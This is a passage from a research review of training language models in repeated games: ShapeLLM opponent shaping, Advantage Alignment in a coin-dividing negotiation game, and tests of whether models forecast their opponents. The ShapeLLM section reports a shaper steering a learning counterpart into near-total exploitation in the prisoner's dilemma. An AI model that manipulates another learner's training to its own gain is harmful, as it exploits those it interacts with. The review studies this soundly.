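Results from hidden-role games also suggest that learning from wins and losses alone has limits. Yu and Li (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found that it did not reliably teach models to infer other players' roles or steer votes. They got better results by adding two training signals together, one for understanding other players and one for influencing them. Influence here means changing what others do within a game, which an ordinary reward can capture. The result supports giving models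 more detailed feedback, but it doesn't show that they need to account for a counterpart's learning.

### A counterpart that is still learning

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested influence on learning more directly with ShapeLLM, which they presented at ICLR 2026. The shaper and its counterpart are separate copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Because the shaper maximises its total reward over five episodes, it benefits from what its counterpart learns between episodes.

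As Garcia Segura and colleagues describe it, both players start from their initial weights only once. The shaper therefore steers a single learner through its training, whereas M-FOS trains against thousands of newly initialised learners. After training, each pair played 100 more games. The baseline is a pair of naive learners.

| Game | Naive pair | Shaper | Shaper's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
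| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 and its victim gets 0, while mutual defection gives 1 each. By the end, the shaper almost always defected and the counterpart almost always cooperated, earning 0.10 per round when defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1. The shaper first reduced its own cooperation, then held it steady long enough to keep the counterpart cooperating, and finally stopped cooperating almost entirely. One likely reason the counterpart didn't recover is that it rarely defected, so it got little evidence that defecting would earn it more.

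The last row of the table shows influence that benefits both sides. The shaper received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, while the counterpart kept the ordinary payoffs and still had a reason to defect. Two naive learners with these payoffs ended in mutual defection. With a shaper, the counterpart learned to cooperate and nearly tripled its reward.

The shaper's prompt includes a running count of past outcomes, so the shaper has more information than its counterpart. To check whether this explained the results, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes from the current episode. The extra information made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies.

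In Chicken, the better-informed learner seemed to benefit, earning 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38. But its advantage came from the words that stood for the moves, which made the opponent likely to swerve from the start. With different words for the opponent's moves, the better-informed learner lost every time, earning 1.00 to the opponent's 3.00. A ShapeLLM agent won against an opponent that used the same words. Shapers also succeeded in all three competitive games against opponents that began with a high, middling or low chance of playing a given move.

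This is much better evidence of influence than FoPO's, because the counterpart learned to behave in a way it otherwise would not have. It is less clear which part of ShapeLLM was responsible. Compared with the better-informed learner, the shaper also remembered earlier episodes, updated less often and used settings tuned for each experiment. Testing an agent that had these features but maximised only its reward in the current episode would show whether the longer objective matters. All the results come from one small model choosing single-word moves in two-player matrix games, without conversation.

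### Removing the influence term from a negotiating model

Piche and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in games closer to real dialogue. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a prisoner's dilemma with disguised labels and on two games of dividing items. In each of the ten rounds of Trust-and-Split, the more elaborate dividing game, the players draw private rock-paper-scissors hands, exchange one free-text message each and then say how many of ten coins they want. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player averages 50 per round if the winning hand always gets all the coins, but 27.5 if both players always demand all of them.

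Reinforcement learning without an influence term made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents reported their hands honestly but still demanded every coin. Ordinary self-play therefore removed the cooperative habits the models had from earlier training.

Advantage Alignment produced mostly cooperative agents. To see which parts of the method mattered, Piche and colleagues removed them one at a time and averaged the rewards over three training runs.

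| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Dividing items without messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.38 | 41.34 |
| No influence term | 1.00 | 83.45 | 29.04 |
| No earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.72 | 42.12 |
| No comparison between games with the same random seed | 2.96 | 108.27 | 26.96 |

Without the influence term, every run became greedy, so the term was necessary. It wasn't sufficient, because removing the earlier opponents ruined the results in one game, and removing the comparison between matched games ruined them in another.

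A general preference for good joint outcomes could also explain higher rewards. The control for this is a set of agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards, which makes them cooperative without making them reciprocate. The table shows what each kind of agent earned in Trust-and-Split. A "greedy agent" is one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Agent | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent earns |
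|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on summed rewards did best with each other, but greedy agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated somewhat less well but lost little to greedy ones. They had learned to cooperate conditionally, which is what the influence term is supposed to teach. The learner that later trained against a frozen copy of such an agent responded by cooperating.

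In the investment game of Duque and colleagues, a critic that lagged behind the policy could make agents temporarily altruistic. This does not explain the gains in language models, because Piche and colleagues use no critic. They compare each game's return with the returns of other games that share its random seed, so the advantages in each group average exactly zero.

With this way of estimating advantages, the return from an earlier round includes everything the agent earns afterwards, so the sum that should record past favours also contains the results of the current move and later ones. A move can get extra credit because both players do better than average after it, or because both do worse, even if there was no favour to return. This may be related to a problem that Piche and colleagues observed. When the influence term had too much weight, agents could increase it by making their own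 advantages negative. The final agents do reciprocate, but the correction that produced this behaviour only partly matches the one in the theory.

The method is also fragile. Two of eight runs in each of the item-dividing games ended with greedy policies. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3 7B in Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down into malformed text.

### Playing well without predicting the counterpart

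Wang and colleagues claim that FoPO improves scores and also develops "genuine strategic foresight" in the model. Testing the second claim requires checking what the model expects its counterpart to do, which can't be inferred from scores alone. Xie, Zhao and Wilson did this for other training methods in *Beyond Successful Play* (October 2026), using a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. Their simulated opponents follow known rules, so the researchers know exactly what each opponent believes and how likely it is to choose each place.

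They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on good moves and tested them against an opponent that models how others learn. The first version learned only which move to make. Over 50 rounds, its average score rose from −13.5 to 2.3 as the seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider. The second version also learned to name the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing its own. It too improved in both roles, but its predictions remained poor. On a small set of recorded games, the squared error of its forecasts fell from 0.168 to 0.131 after fine-tuning, but always answering "50%" would have given an error of 0.052.

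This is possible because a player only needs to know which hiding place is more likely, so forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same move. A model can also learn useful habits, such as switching after a loss, without representing the opponent.

Xie and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's actual beliefs, and the share of its moves that matched the best available one rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. When they gave it beliefs shuffled between situations, its moves were significantly worse than with the correct beliefs. The shuffled beliefs have the same format and range of values, so the benefit must come from their content. A FoPO run with shuffled pairs would apply the same control to training.

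Researchers could run the same kind of test on FoPO's models. Partway through recorded Taboo games, they could ask the PPO and FoPO attackers how likely the defender is to guess on its next turn, and compare the answers with what defenders do. More accurate forecasts from the FoPO model would support the claim about foresight. Equally poor forecasts would count against that claim, but they wouldn't rule out influence on a counterpart's learning, since tit-for-tat teaches a naive learner to cooperate without predicting anything.
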